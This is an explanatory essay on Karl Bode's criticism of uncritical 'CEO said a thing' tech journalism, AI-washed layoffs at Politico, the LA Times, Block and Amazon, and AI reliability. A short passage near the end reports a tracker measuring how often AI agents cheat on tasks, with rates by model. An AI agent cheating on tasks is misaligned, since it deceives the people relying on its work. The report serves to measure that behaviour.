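# Karl Bode's skepticism of AI hype and executive claims about automation

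## Who Karl Bode is and how they think executives' claims become news

Karl Bode is a freelance reporter in Seattle who covers technology, telecommunications, media and consumer rights. Bode started in journalism covering telecom and helped build DSLReports, a now-closed website about broadband service. Bode now studies broadband access at the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, a nonprofit that promotes community-owned networks, and publishes a newsletter, The Fine Print\*. By June 2026 Bode had written 4,133 posts for the technology blog Techdirt.

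Much of Bode's recent writing is about generative AI, software trained on large amounts of existing material to produce text, images, code or other content. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use large language models (LLMs), which developers train to predict and produce text. Companies also sell AI agents, which are models that use tools such as a browser or a code editor to carry out a task over many steps.

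Bode grants that some AI software is useful but objects to how the public comes to believe things about it. Executives overstate what the technology does or will soon do, and news outlets repeat the claims without checking them. The coverage then helps the company attract investors, raise its share price, or blame technology for layoffs that had financial causes, which critics call AI-washing. In *The Problem with "CEO Said a Thing" Journalism* (2026), an April interview on Paris Marx's podcast Tech Won't Save Us, Bode illustrated this effect with Allbirds, a shoe company whose shares, by Bode's account, jumped 300 percent when it announced a move into AI.

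Either step can happen without the other. An executive can exaggerate to a reporter who checks the claim, and a reporter can repeat an unchecked claim that later turns out to be true. So evidence about how good AI is doesn't settle the second step, the charge that journalists repeat executives' claims without checking them.

### Four rules for repeating an executive

Bode calls the second step "CEO said a thing!" journalism. In the March 2026 essay *"CEO Said A Thing!" Journalism*, Bode defines it as parroting a business leader's claims with "absolutely no context, correction, or challenge whatsoever". Roush (2026) passed the essay on to business reporters on March 30 in *The problem with "CEO says" journalism*.

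The essay includes mock ground rules for reporters who want to practise the genre. They must never challenge what an executive said, even if the executive has a long history of false promises, and they must leave that history out. They must not call an independent expert, since that slows publication and reduces traffic. They must also never follow up to tell readers whether a claim came true, especially if the executive made it before a big merger.

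Only two of the four, the ones about context and experts, appear in Bode's earlier, shorter essay from the first weeks of 2026, *The Media Can't Stop Propping Up Elon Musk's Phony Supergenius Engineer Mythology*. The essay criticized coverage of Elon Musk's announcement that SpaceX would shift from settling Mars to building AI satellite factories on the moon. This seems to be the first time Bode used the phrase "CEO said a thing" about an AI claim. The Pixel Envy blog post *'CEO Said a Thing' Journalism Props Up the Myth of Elon Musk* then applied the phrase to a podcast on which Musk said that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within 36 months, and the host spent ten minutes discussing this as if it were settled.

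Techdirt had already made this complaint in a June 2024 post, telling journalists that not every stray thought of Musk's deserved coverage. 404 Media's headline *Elon Musk Tweeted a Thing* uses nearly the same phrase.

### What the articles behind the headlines contain

Bode's March essay is mostly a list of headlines, each followed by the refrain "CEO said a thing!" One headline, from the consumer technology site TechRadar, is about Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. The article, *Sam Altman predicts artificial superintelligence (AGI) will happen this year*, is from January 2025 and is a fair example to check against the rules.

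The source was Altman's blog post looking back on nine years of OpenAI. Altman wrote that "we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as AI systems generally smarter than humans. OpenAI uses superintelligence to mean systems that are smarter still. In a separate sentence, Altman wrote that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce in 2025. TechRadar's writer combined the two sentences into a prediction of AGI in 2025 and treated AGI and superintelligence as the same thing. VentureBeat (2025) described the post as "massive hype" and noted that Altman gave no timeline for AGI.

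Bode accuses the press of copying executives, but this headline is worse than that, because the writer made a bolder forecast than Altman had published. Bode seems not to have noticed, and reprints the headline as something Altman said.

The article mostly fails to follow the rules. The writer never asks whether the claim is plausible and doesn't mention Altman's earlier forecasts. The article does cite Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had told the writer in a previous interview to expect AGI by 2029, which at least gives the reader a later date to compare. It also cites Alan Thompson, who keeps an online countdown to AGI and had just raised it to 88 percent. Using the countdown to support Altman's claim is circular, because Thompson had raised it partly in response to Altman's post.

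The fourth rule fails outright. Some months later, the same editor returned to the subject in TechRadar's *Sam Altman thinks superintelligence is within our grasp*, remarked that AGI had not arrived, and contrasted Altman's new predictions with a paper in which Apple researchers reported that the reasoning models of the day collapsed on planning puzzles past a certain difficulty. The criticism is late and mild, and the editor does not own up to the January headline, but does return to the claim and challenge it.

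Fortune, which Bode ranks among the three worst offenders with Business Insider and Forbes, also looks less bad on a closer reading. Bode lists its August 2025 headline about Altman calling Gen Z the luckiest generation in history. That headline, from *Sam Altman says Gen Z are the 'luckiest' kids in history* (Lichtenberg, 2025), continues "despite mounting job displacement dread", so the words Bode quotes include some of the missing context. Two weeks after Altman's January post, Fortune had also run *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations* (Nolan, 2025), about Altman's attempt to quell rumors that OpenAI had already built AGI. But that story partly supports Bode's criticism, since it too reports something a CEO posted.

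A third example concerns Tim Sweeney, who runs Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*. Bode wrote that Sweeney "falsely" said a handful of people would soon be able to use AI to generate games of the quality and scope of Nintendo's *Breath of the Wild*. Gamepressure's *"I think that's a good thing"* quotes a narrower claim. Sweeney imagined a ten-person team building such a game with the AI "just doing all the dialogue", and thought this would be possible "over the next few years". Those years have not passed, so the forecast is not yet false. Axios' *The video game industry's new cheat code* (August 2026) described gamers posting playable demos they had built with LLMs, many of them resembling popular shooters, and noted that limitations remained. Such demos fall far short of *Breath of the Wild*, but they don't disprove Sweeney's forecast. Bode could have complained instead that reporters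 printed the claim without asking a game developer how much of such a game's cost is dialogue, a criticism that would hold whether or not the forecast comes true.

### Why Bode blames the owners

Bode's explanation for this goes back to telecom. As a new reporter, Bode noticed that mainstream stories about the big broadband companies didn't mention that they were monopolies. Bode was young and insecure, and at first wondered whether they were misreading the stories. In *Government Power, Media Empires, and the Fight for an Informed Public*, a 2026 episode of the podcast Community Broadband Bits, Bode says the cable companies then ran out of new subscribers, so they bought media companies to keep growing, and regulators let them.

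In Bode's account, critics warned before Sprint merged with T-Mobile that the deal would bring more than 10,000 layoffs and higher wireless prices. Before AT&T bought Time Warner, they warned that the debt would lead to layoffs and worse programming. Bode says that the critics were right both times and that nobody in power learned anything, which is why Warner Bros. could be heading in 2026 for its fourth buyer in about twenty years. Bode gives no figures in the episode. This history probably led to the fourth rule. Merger promises are among the easiest business claims to check, because a few years after the deal closes, reporters can see whether the promised jobs exist. A reporter who has repeatedly watched the press skip that check will not expect it to do better with a forecast about AGI.

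The mergers also give newsroom owners a motive. In *'Trump Said A Thing' Journalism Must Stop*, an August 2026 Techdirt post that extends the phrase to politicians, Bode argues that corporate owners want their mergers approved, like tax cuts and avoid upsetting advertisers and event sponsors. Bode concludes that their outlets serve the "extraction class", meaning wealthy owners and executives who profit by taking value from workers and customers.

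In the conversation with Marx, Bode also describes how individual reporters are selected. Executives choose who interviews them, Bode argues, and they choose people who will not challenge them, so a big interview is poor evidence of a reporter's skill. Meanwhile, layoffs remove the more critical staff. Bode also makes concessions that the essay mostly lacks. Every large outlet has "a half dozen or more" excellent reporters, and Bode praises *The New Yorker* for a long investigation of Altman's honesty. That investigation counts against the theory, which holds that the corporate press is incapable of such work. Bode answers that such work is the exception.

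Other critics of the same articles blame the pressure to attract clicks and publish quickly. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, approvingly reprinted parts of the essay in *CEO said a thing!*. A reader replied that most journalists are not involved in any scheme to protect wealth, and that a bold claim gets more clicks without a caveat and takes less time to write. 404 Media similarly describes dozens of reporters writing the same post to rank well in search results. Marx raised the point too, and some research supports it. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) links uncritical AI coverage to reporters who are short of time and rely on public relations material, and cites an earlier analysis in which specialist technology sites averaged 50 articles a day.

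Bode's argument can partly answer this. Merged companies carry debt, and Bode says the first thing they do is fire experienced beat reporters, so consolidation may cause the haste. But Bode is inconsistent about clicks. In the essay, Bode attributes the missing expert to the pursuit of advertising traffic, then doubts that many people read these stories and suggests that they exist to comfort executives, advertisers and sources. If hardly anyone reads the stories, traffic cannot be the reason to publish them.

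The remedy depends on the cause. The press critic Dan Froomkin has called on newsroom leaders to ban headlines that relay doubtful statements by Donald Trump. Bode agrees with the aim but thinks asking is useless. Bode's proposed remedies include antitrust enforcement, limits on media ownership, better media education, worker-owned outlets and a restored public media. On Tech Won't Save Us, Bode draws on Victor Pickard, a media scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, and summarizes Pickard's view as being that corporate power and journalism cannot coexist because their financial interests differ. Public funding would remove both advertisers and owners who want mergers.

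Public media might not remove the problem. Canada has a major public broadcaster, which Marx considers underfunded, but researchers there still found that technology news was optimistic and that critical voices on AI were rare in established media. Rasmus Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, reports this finding in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. His summary does not separate public from commercial outlets, so the Canadian result only hints that having a public broadcaster is not enough.

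### How common the practice is

Headlines that a critic picked for being bad can show only that the practice exists. Bode gives a number once, in the August 2026 post, which claims without a source that 75 percent of the US press treats Republicans and most rich white men gently.

Related research has counted whom reporters quote. The Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate* examined eight months of AI coverage in six British outlets in 2018. Industry products, initiatives or announcements prompted nearly 60 percent of the articles, and 33 percent of the distinct sources came from industry, almost twice the share from academia. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) examined *New York Times* articles from January to March 2024 and found a heavier tilt toward industry, with 67 percent of the people quoted working in commercial technology. Civil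 society groups accounted for 3.5 percent of the people mentioned. Barakat also found that reporters tended to call industry people "AI experts", while they called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert" and made critics from outside the industry seem like contrarians.

These figures support Bode's third rule fairly well, but quoting an executive is not the same as endorsing what they say, since a reporter also has to quote a claim to show that it is false.

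Studies of tone suggest the opposite. *Disappointment or hype?*, a content analysis of three prominent US dailies, finds their coverage cautious overall and focused more on present uses than on speculative futures. Lee and Park's *Framing Generative AI* (2026) finds that *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* wrote most often about AI's effects on society and the economy. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) reports that North American news about AI stresses cautionary values more than coverage elsewhere does, although much of the gap arises because the region's journalists write more gloomily about other subjects too.

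The studies' dates may explain some of the conflict. Nielsen cites a review of 30 studies that found mostly positive coverage, but most of that research predates the boom in generative AI, and later work has recorded growing negativity. The samples also differ from Bode's targets, since three elite dailies can't be assumed to represent Fortune or Business Insider. But Bode extends the charge to Reuters, the Associated Press and *The New York Times*, and the tone studies are some evidence against that broader claim.

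They carry less weight than they seem to, because a cautionary article can still be deferential. If an executive announces that AI will eliminate half of all office jobs, or warns of catastrophe as several did in September 2026, a reporter who repeats the claim without examining it has written a gloomy story and still followed all four of Bode's rules.

*Disappointment or hype?* found that the tone was more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools, which is the most useful result for Bode. It fits the idea that leaving out the independent expert changes the story. Another possible explanation is that reporters use a single company source mainly for product launches, which get positive coverage anyway. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to take a large sample of executives' claims, including those on business sites, and count how many were neither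 challenged in the same article nor checked later.

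## Layoffs blamed on AI, and the charge that they hide cost-cutting

When a chief executive cuts thousands of jobs and gives AI as the reason, reporters can rarely check the claim that day, because few people outside the company know what those workers did or whether software now does it. Bode distrusts the stated reason. In Techdirt's *The LA Times’ Political Rating “AI” Is A Silly Joke* (2025), Bode wrote that most big media owners see AI primarily as a way to cut corners, cut costs and undermine organized labor, and that whether it works is "usually an afterthought".

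That charge has at least three versions. AI may be a false excuse for job cuts the company would have made anyway, whether or not the software does anything. This is AI-washing in the strict sense. Managers may instead wrongly believe that AI can do the work, in which case the work goes undone and they eventually have to rehire. Or AI may do some of the work, but worse, and the company keeps it because it is cheap and customers tolerate the lower quality. A wish to weaken a union could be a motive in any of these cases.

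Bode tends to assert several versions of the charge that layoffs blamed on AI hide cost-cutting, sometimes in the same post, but evidence for one version often counts against another. An owner who sincerely expects software to write policy reports isn't using it as a pretext, and a tool that has taken over part of someone's job, even if it does the work badly, is a real cause of the job loss. Most of Bode's examples come from newsrooms.

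### Politico

Politico, the political news site owned by Axel Springer, introduced two AI tools that its journalists objected to. One published live summaries of 2024 presidential campaign events. In Techdirt's *Politico’s Rushed Adoption Of Half-Cooked ‘AI’ Continues To Go Terribly*, from August 2025, Bode cites journalist Brian Merchant's report that management told editorial staff about one new AI product an hour before it launched. The summaries misspelled the name of Kamala Harris's mother, and Politico removed the entry without a correction. At the vice-presidential debate, the tool reproduced JD Vance's phrase "illegal immigrants", which Politico's own writers are not allowed to use.

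The other tool, Report Builder, wrote custom reports for Politico Pro subscribers from the site's past coverage. Ariel Wittenberg, a reporter who chaired the union, asked it about the effects of President Biden's oil policies. It produced a page and a half that covered only Trump's policies. The report cited real Politico articles at the bottom, so a subscriber who spotted the error might have blamed the reporters who wrote them.

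The union, the PEN Guild, had about 250 members at Politico and a 2024 contract that covered AI. The contract required management to give 60 days' notice of technology that would materially affect members' duties, Wittenberg told Wired in an interview excerpted in *Politico, E&E News union gear up for AI fight* (Roush, 2025). It also required human oversight wherever Politico used AI to assist newsgathering. The union said it had received neither notice nor a chance to bargain, and the two sides went to an arbitration hearing in July 2025.

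Management's main defense was that the tools were experiments exempt from the newsroom's standards, according to a Nieman Lab report on the hearing transcript that Roush summarized in *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn't be held to editorial standards* (2025). Joe Schatz, the deputy editor-in-chief, testified that Report Builder was "outside the newsroom" because engineers had built it and editors did not review its output. Bode calls this incoherent in Techdirt's *Politico Management Insists "AI" Shouldn't Be Held To Any Sort Of Human Editorial Standards*. The argument is at least circular, because the union was complaining that nobody reviewed the reports, and management used that lack of review to argue that none was required.

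Politico made a better argument outside the hearing. Semafor's *Politico’s AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says* quotes a statement that subscribers had requested a customizable summary more than any other feature, and that the tool was still in testing. Politico's leaders also said the tool resembled a search engine for existing stories and did not replace any journalist's job. Their product team fixed some of the errors the newsroom reported.

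The arbitrator sided with the union on November 26, 2025, according to the Guild's statement, *Politico agrees to shut down both AI tools*. In Techdirt's *Politico’s Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI*, Bode reports that the arbitrator found Politico broke the contract by failing to provide notice, human oversight or an opportunity to bargain. The arbitrator called some of Report Builder's output "erroneous and even absurd". After months of talks about a remedy, management agreed in 2026 to shut down Report Builder and not revive the live summaries, as the union's parent organization announced in NABET-CWA's *Journalists Shut Down AI Slop at POLITICO*.

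All three of Bode's Politico posts support the view that AI does some of the work, but worse. In the first, he also writes that many media owners "genuinely believe modern LLMs are more capable than they actually are", and points out that Axel Springer's chief executive, Mathias Döpfner, ordered every employee to use AI or file reports explaining why not. An owner who wanted AI only as cover for cost-cutting would hardly need to make people use it. But Bode also writes in that post that these managers have "zero interest" in whether the software works, which is hard to reconcile with a sincere belief that it does.

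None of the posts shows a company using AI as a false excuse for layoffs. The Politico dispute was about notice and accuracy, not dismissals. Bode's closest example of AI replacing newsroom workers is a sentence in the first post, where he says that Microsoft automated its MSN news site to lower labor costs and then published falsehoods. The evidence that Politico wanted to weaken the union is also indirect, since a company might skip a 60-day notice period out of hostility to its union or because it was in a hurry. The arbitrator did not need to decide which, since either would break the contract.

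The contract mattered more than the quality of the evidence, because reporters at a non-union site with the same tools could have documented the same errors but would have had no hearing at which to present them. Bode notes that most American journalists have no union. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) reports that 85 to 90 NewsGuild contracts have explicit AI provisions, and that nearly 90 percent of the US workforce, about 130 million people, lacks union representation.

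### The *Los Angeles Times*

Patrick Soon-Shiong, the biotech billionaire who owns the *Los Angeles Times*, had been talking about an AI "bias meter" since late 2024, when Techdirt's *LA Times Billionaire Owner Hilariously Thinks He Can Solve Media Bias* mocked the plan. He launched it in March 2025 as Insights. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), the tool labels opinion pieces by political position and adds a summary with opposing views. Gizmodo's *LA Times Will Label Opinion Articles With AI-Powered ‘Bias Meter’* reports that the counterarguments came from models made by the AI search company Perplexity. Bode says no human reviewed them before publication.

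Within about a day, the tool had added counterpoints to a column by Gustavo Arellano, who had argued that the city of Anaheim should not forget its history with the Ku Klux Klan. Ryan Mac of *The New York Times* drew attention to the counterpoints, and the *Los Angeles Times* removed them. Under another column, which warned about unregulated AI, the tool generated a response saying that regulation "risks stifling innovation". Bode treats that as a defense of owner Patrick Soon-Shiong's investments, but Soon-Shiong built the tool to produce opposing views, and it would presumably have produced a case for regulation under a column that opposed it.

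Soon-Shiong said in a public letter that more varied viewpoints would support the paper's journalistic mission and help readers. The paper kept the tool after the Klan episode, and the Washington Examiner's *Los Angeles Times offers AI-generated dissents on opinion pieces* (2025) describes it as still running in mid-April.

Bode stresses that Soon-Shiong had already fired many journalists before the AI tool appeared. This weakens the claim that AI was an excuse for the layoffs, as does the tool's purpose. It rebuts the paper's own columnists, which the paper had not been paying anyone to do. The post better supports the explanation that Soon-Shiong holds a mistaken belief about AI and has a financial interest in it, because Bode says that he invests heavily in medical automation and so has reason to think that such software is more competent than it is. The post also supports the complaint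 about poor work. Its sentence about undermining organized labor is a generalization about media owners that this case does little to support.

### Block and Amazon

The clearest case of a company citing AI as a cause of mass layoffs comes from outside the media. In February 2026 Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, cut about 4,000 jobs, nearly half of its staff, and said that "intelligence tools" had changed how a company works. He warned that other companies could soon do the same. Fortune (2026) quoted the analyst Stephen Innes, who called the cuts a public case study and said that other large employers had played down the link to AI while "Block did not".

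Within days of Block's layoff announcement, Bloomberg's *Dorsey’s 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026) reported suspicions that the company was using AI as an excuse. Gizmodo's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Cut Half Its Staff* notes that Dorsey later admitted to having hired too many people during the pandemic. Bloomberg columnist Kowitt (2026), in *Jack Dorsey's Mass Job Cuts Expose Tech's Bogus Narrative*, accepted that AI was a factor but thought the story hid absentee leadership, overexpansion and questionable acquisitions. Block's gross profit had risen 24 percent in the latest quarter, so the cuts were not an emergency measure, though profitable companies also cut costs.

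Bode's March essay on "CEO said a thing!" journalism, published the following month, mentions neither Dorsey nor Block, although the episode would have suited it. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI and is far more enthusiastic about it than Bode, did argue that companies that had overhired were using AI as a convenient excuse. He told an interviewer that the whole idea of labor displacement was "100% incorrect", as Fortune (2026) reported in March. Andreessen believes that AI is already taking over much of the workload of most programmers and that this need not lead to layoffs. So one can accept that companies are AI-washing their job cuts and still think that the technology is very good. An investor in AI also has an obvious reason to blame layoffs on overhiring rather than on AI products.

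Unlike critics who blame overhiring for the layoffs, Dash (2026), a veteran technology blogger, argues that large organizations need some spare staff to reach their maximum output, so cutting staff to the minimum is not in a company's interest. In Dash's view, the technology explanation hides a political and social goal. This is close to Bode's charge about labor and has the same weakness, because an observer who sees only the layoffs can't easily tell whether a company wants to discipline workers or save money.

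The essayist Freddie deBoer adds that layoffs show what employers believe about AI, not whether it works. Block's cuts are evidence that Dorsey expects a smaller staff with AI to cope, but only if he was sincere. If the smaller staff can't cope, that will show up later in outages, delayed products or quiet rehiring.

Amazon is a harder case than Block because the company gave more than one explanation for its layoffs. Early in 2026 it announced 16,000 job cuts. In *The Dangers of “Vibe Reporting” About AI*, the computer scientist and author Cal Newport compares two reports of the cuts. Quartz ran a headline implying that AI was taking jobs, and nothing in the article contradicted it. The article gave the number of people affected, described their benefits and quoted executives who would not rule out more losses. CNBC attributed the same cuts to Amazon wanting fewer layers of management. Newport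 complains that the Quartz article makes no false claims about AI but still leaves readers with the impression that AI caused the layoffs.

Newport is right about the omission, but Quartz did not invent the connection to AI. henry.codes' *AI at work is anti-labor by design*, a blog post that collects layoff news, cites an Al Jazeera report on 14,000 earlier Amazon cuts. Amazon made those cuts after its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that AI would probably lead to job losses. "Fewer layers" is the company's own explanation, so a reporter who blames bureaucracy instead of AI is still repeating Amazon's claim, and Bode's rules would require checking it too.

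The most direct way to check whether AI caused a layoff is to ask which tasks the departed staff did and what does them now. If Amazon removed managers and no software has taken over their approvals and scheduling, AI did not displace them. Job advertisements would show whether the company refilled the posts within a year, which would suggest a mistake, or opened the same posts in a cheaper country, which would suggest ordinary cost-cutting. Past headcount would help show whether it had overhired. Fortune reports that Amazon doubled its workforce between 2019 and 2021 and cut nearly 30,000 people in the year to March 2026. But most of Amazon's employees work in warehouses and delivery, while these cuts hit corporate staff, so the doubling is only limited evidence of overhiring in its offices.

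Companies can also cut jobs to pay for AI that does none of the work those employees did, which fits none of the three versions. When the software company Atlassian cut staff in March 2026, its chief executive, Mike Cannon-Brookes, wrote that the aim was partly to "self-fund further investment in AI". AI was a real reason for those layoffs, but they were also cost-cutting.

### Counting the reasons companies give

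In the United States, companies explicitly attributed about 55,000 of roughly 1.1 million job cuts to AI through November 2025, and more than 128,000 to "restructuring", according to a December commentary in Fortune (2025). The commentary accuses companies of hiding AI's role, the opposite of Bode's charge that they inflate it. It cites unnamed experts who put the true number of cuts influenced by automation above 150,000.

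Executives can overstate or understate AI's role in layoffs, depending on their audience. Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* (2026) describes chief executives caught between investors, who want proof that AI spending is paying off, and employees, who don't want to hear that they are replaceable. In 2024 the payments company Klarna advertised that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. By August 2026, Axios found, executives had become more careful about connecting AI to job cuts. If that continues, companies could officially blame fewer layoffs on AI even as it causes more of them.

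New York State requires companies to disclose which layoffs AI caused, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who posts as random walker, cites this as part of the evidence that companies are AI-washing the layoffs of software engineers. A company may exaggerate more freely to investors than to a state agency. But it might also leave AI off the form to avoid attention from the state, so the omission doesn't prove that AI played no part.

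Blaming layoffs on AI doesn't seem to please shareholders much. *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Mark Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, examined how share prices reacted to announcements of AI-linked layoffs and found an average return close to zero. The jump in Allbirds' shares, which Bode cited, therefore looks unusual. Executives could still be blaming AI to please shareholders, since Ma also says that managers expect the cuts to raise the company's value. He adds that such layoffs sour employees on AI, and that employee sentiment is among the best predictors of whether AI makes a company more productive.

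### Surveys and employment data

The source behind Tangermann's headline is much better than the headline suggests. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026 for *Firm Data on AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper. They used standing survey panels run by three central banks and an Australian university. In the American and British panels, staff confirm each person's position and do not pay for answers, which keeps out the impostors common in paid online surveys. About 69 percent of the firms used AI. More than 90 percent of the executives reported no effect on employment at their own firm over the previous three years, and 89 percent reported none on productivity, measured as sales per employee.

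This is the best evidence for AI-washing in general, because the executives were not talking to investors or the press. If AI had already made large numbers of workers unnecessary, the executives should have noticed. The survey did not cover what the firms had told the public, or whether they had laid anyone off for another reason and blamed AI. The tenth that did see an effect could include some very large employers. Tangermann writes that the lack of results is "not stopping them" from laying people off, but the survey doesn't show that the executives who saw no benefit are the ones making the cuts. The survey also closed before the Block layoffs, and seven months before Tangermann reported the results in late August.

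The same executives predicted that over the next three years AI would raise productivity by 1.4 percent and reduce employment by 0.7 percent, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. American executives predicted a 1.2 percent fall in employment, while American employees in a companion survey expected employment at their firms to grow by 0.5 percent. A firm that cuts staff now because of such a forecast isn't lying when it cites AI, but it is acting on what it expects AI to do rather than on anything AI has done.

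A second NBER paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), drew on a survey of nearly 750 executives and found little sign of an overall decline in jobs in the near term. Executives at large companies expected AI to shrink their workforces, while those at small companies expected modest growth, with routine clerical work declining. This may partly explain why the news looks worse than the totals, since layoffs at large companies get more coverage than hiring at small ones.

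AI may reduce jobs more through slower hiring than through layoffs. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a summary of the larger survey, says about two-thirds of the expected reduction would come from hiring fewer people. Companies don't have to announce or explain jobs they never open, so they have less occasion for AI-washing. Young workers should feel the slowdown in hiring first.

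*No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) reports that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had earlier estimated the gap at 16 percent, using records from the payroll company ADP and adjusting for shocks that hit a whole firm. If a company cut staff across the board to save money and then blamed AI, the cuts alone would not produce a gap between its exposed and unexposed jobs. The gap is therefore evidence against the idea that AI is only ever an excuse, but it doesn't show whether the software does the work that young people used to do or managers merely expect it to.

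Other countries show weaker signs that AI is affecting jobs. The Banque de France reported in October 2026, in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but it found no discernible drop in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring there also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Since the decline also reached those jobs, it probably has some other cause, such as a weak economy, and a Canadian employer who blamed AI for it would deserve suspicion. A Danish study cited by Yotzov and colleagues found that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or employment as of 2024.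 None of these studies records what employers said or intended, so they can make a motive more or less plausible but can't establish one.

Freelance work provides clearer evidence of whether AI is replacing workers or serving as an excuse for cuts, because a client who stops commissioning translations has no union to weaken, no shareholders to impress and no need to give a reason. Yotzov and colleagues cite research by Teutloff and others which found that ChatGPT lowered demand for freelance writing and translation tasks by 20 to 50 percent, while demand for machine learning programming rose 24 percent. Some clients may have overestimated the software, and many may have accepted a worse translation because it was nearly free, the kind of trade-off Bode accuses publishers of making.

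## Whether AI is oversold: products, profits and warnings of catastrophe

Bode complains that companies push consumer AI on people who never asked for it. In a July 2026 Techdirt post, Bode cites the "frequently incorrect" AI summaries that Meta attaches to stories on Facebook, but the post gives no error rate for them. Bode also argues that the investment in AI may never pay off, and that warnings of an AI catastrophe are largely marketing.

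### Unreliable products

Some of Techdirt's criticism of AI would apply even if the software worked well. In early February 2026 Matt Shumer, who created the AI writing tool HyperWrite, published an essay called "Something Big Is Happening". It drew more than 60 million views in two days, according to RealClearWorld's *Stop the AI Panic* (2026). Shumer wrote that he now described in plain English the software he wanted, left his computer for four hours and came back to finished work that needed no corrections.

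The reply, Techdirt's *If You're Going To Defend AI And Whine About Its Critics*, calls the essay "worth a read" and does not dispute Shumer's account of programming. The writer notes that Shumer sells automation software and accepts that people may be excited about automation, but mainly faults Shumer for leaving out harms, including missed climate goals, data center pollution in Black neighborhoods, the use of AI against unions, and the industry's precarious finances.

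The reply also criticizes a *New York Times* article for not explaining why the public dislikes AI until its 38th paragraph. A commenter who checked Techdirt's links wrote that the article had already covered hostile polling, copyright lawsuits and the possibility of a bubble by that point. If the commenter is right, the reply omitted context, as it accused others of doing.

Shumer's claim about programming looks more plausible now than it did in February. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures them by their time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines this as how long people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling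 about every 3.6 months.

A 27-hour horizon means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take humans 27 hours, not that it works for 27 hours. That success rate falls far short of "no corrections needed", and the tasks mostly involve software. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes enthusiasts for sharing the results as a sign that AI will soon replace much of the office workforce.

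Mathematical results are harder for a skeptic to discount. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof, found by about 10,000 AI agents, that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The proof solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*, although mathematicians dispute who deserves credit for the method. That month Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A program verified every step, so readers don't have to take the company's word for it, and Bode's usual objection that reporters believed an executive doesn't apply.

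Some of Bode's criticism here is outdated because AI has become more capable. In *Your Software Is Not Sentient* (May 2026), he explained chatbots with a four-year-old passage by Gary Marcus, who wrote that such systems only match patterns and aren't "remotely intelligent". Bode added that they are a "stochastic parrot". Whatever their merits as claims about consciousness, these descriptions are now a poor guide to what the software can do.

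Bode's criticism of AI's reliability is better supported. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86 percent when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Someone who uses a product every day will therefore run into inconsistency that a demonstration doesn't show.

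Most of the errors involved vision. *An Exam for Active Observers*, published in July 2026, tested six leading models on visual puzzles such as counting faces or tangled loops. The best model solved 10.6 percent of them, while three human participants averaged 96.1 percent. Companies have since replaced several of the models tested.

Text can mislead models too. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on graduate economics problems. Adding a red herring cut their average accuracy from 55 to 44 percent when researchers did not ask them to explain their answers. That average includes weak models, and accuracy on the unaltered problems ranged from 27 to 83 percent.

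The choice of model matters even more for AI agents. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Because models differ so much, even within one company, "AI is unreliable" is too broad to be very useful. The narrower complaint that companies release products before they are dependable fits these results much better, and a proof by the best model doesn't show whether Meta checked its Facebook summaries.

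### Profits

Most of the July post is about Meta's smart glasses. Their "conversation focus" feature amplifies the voice of the person the wearer is talking to. Meta limited it to three hours a month for owners who didn't buy a $19.99 subscription. The Verge found that the feature kept working with the internet switched off, because it runs on chips inside the glasses. Meta said most people would never reach the limit. Bode calls the change enshittification, Cory Doctorow's word for the way platforms worsen their service over time to take more from users and business customers.

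Bode presents the limit as an attempt to recover costs. Bode argues that AI "may never be profitable" and that tech companies, deep in debt from building data centers, are raising prices ahead of a likely bubble. But the glasses feature uses none of Meta's servers and adds nothing to its data center bills, so the fee isn't evidence that AI costs too much to run. Bode also compares the limit to Comcast's broadband caps, which Bode says had no technical justification either. That comparison supports an accusation of greed better than it supports the claim that AI is unprofitable.

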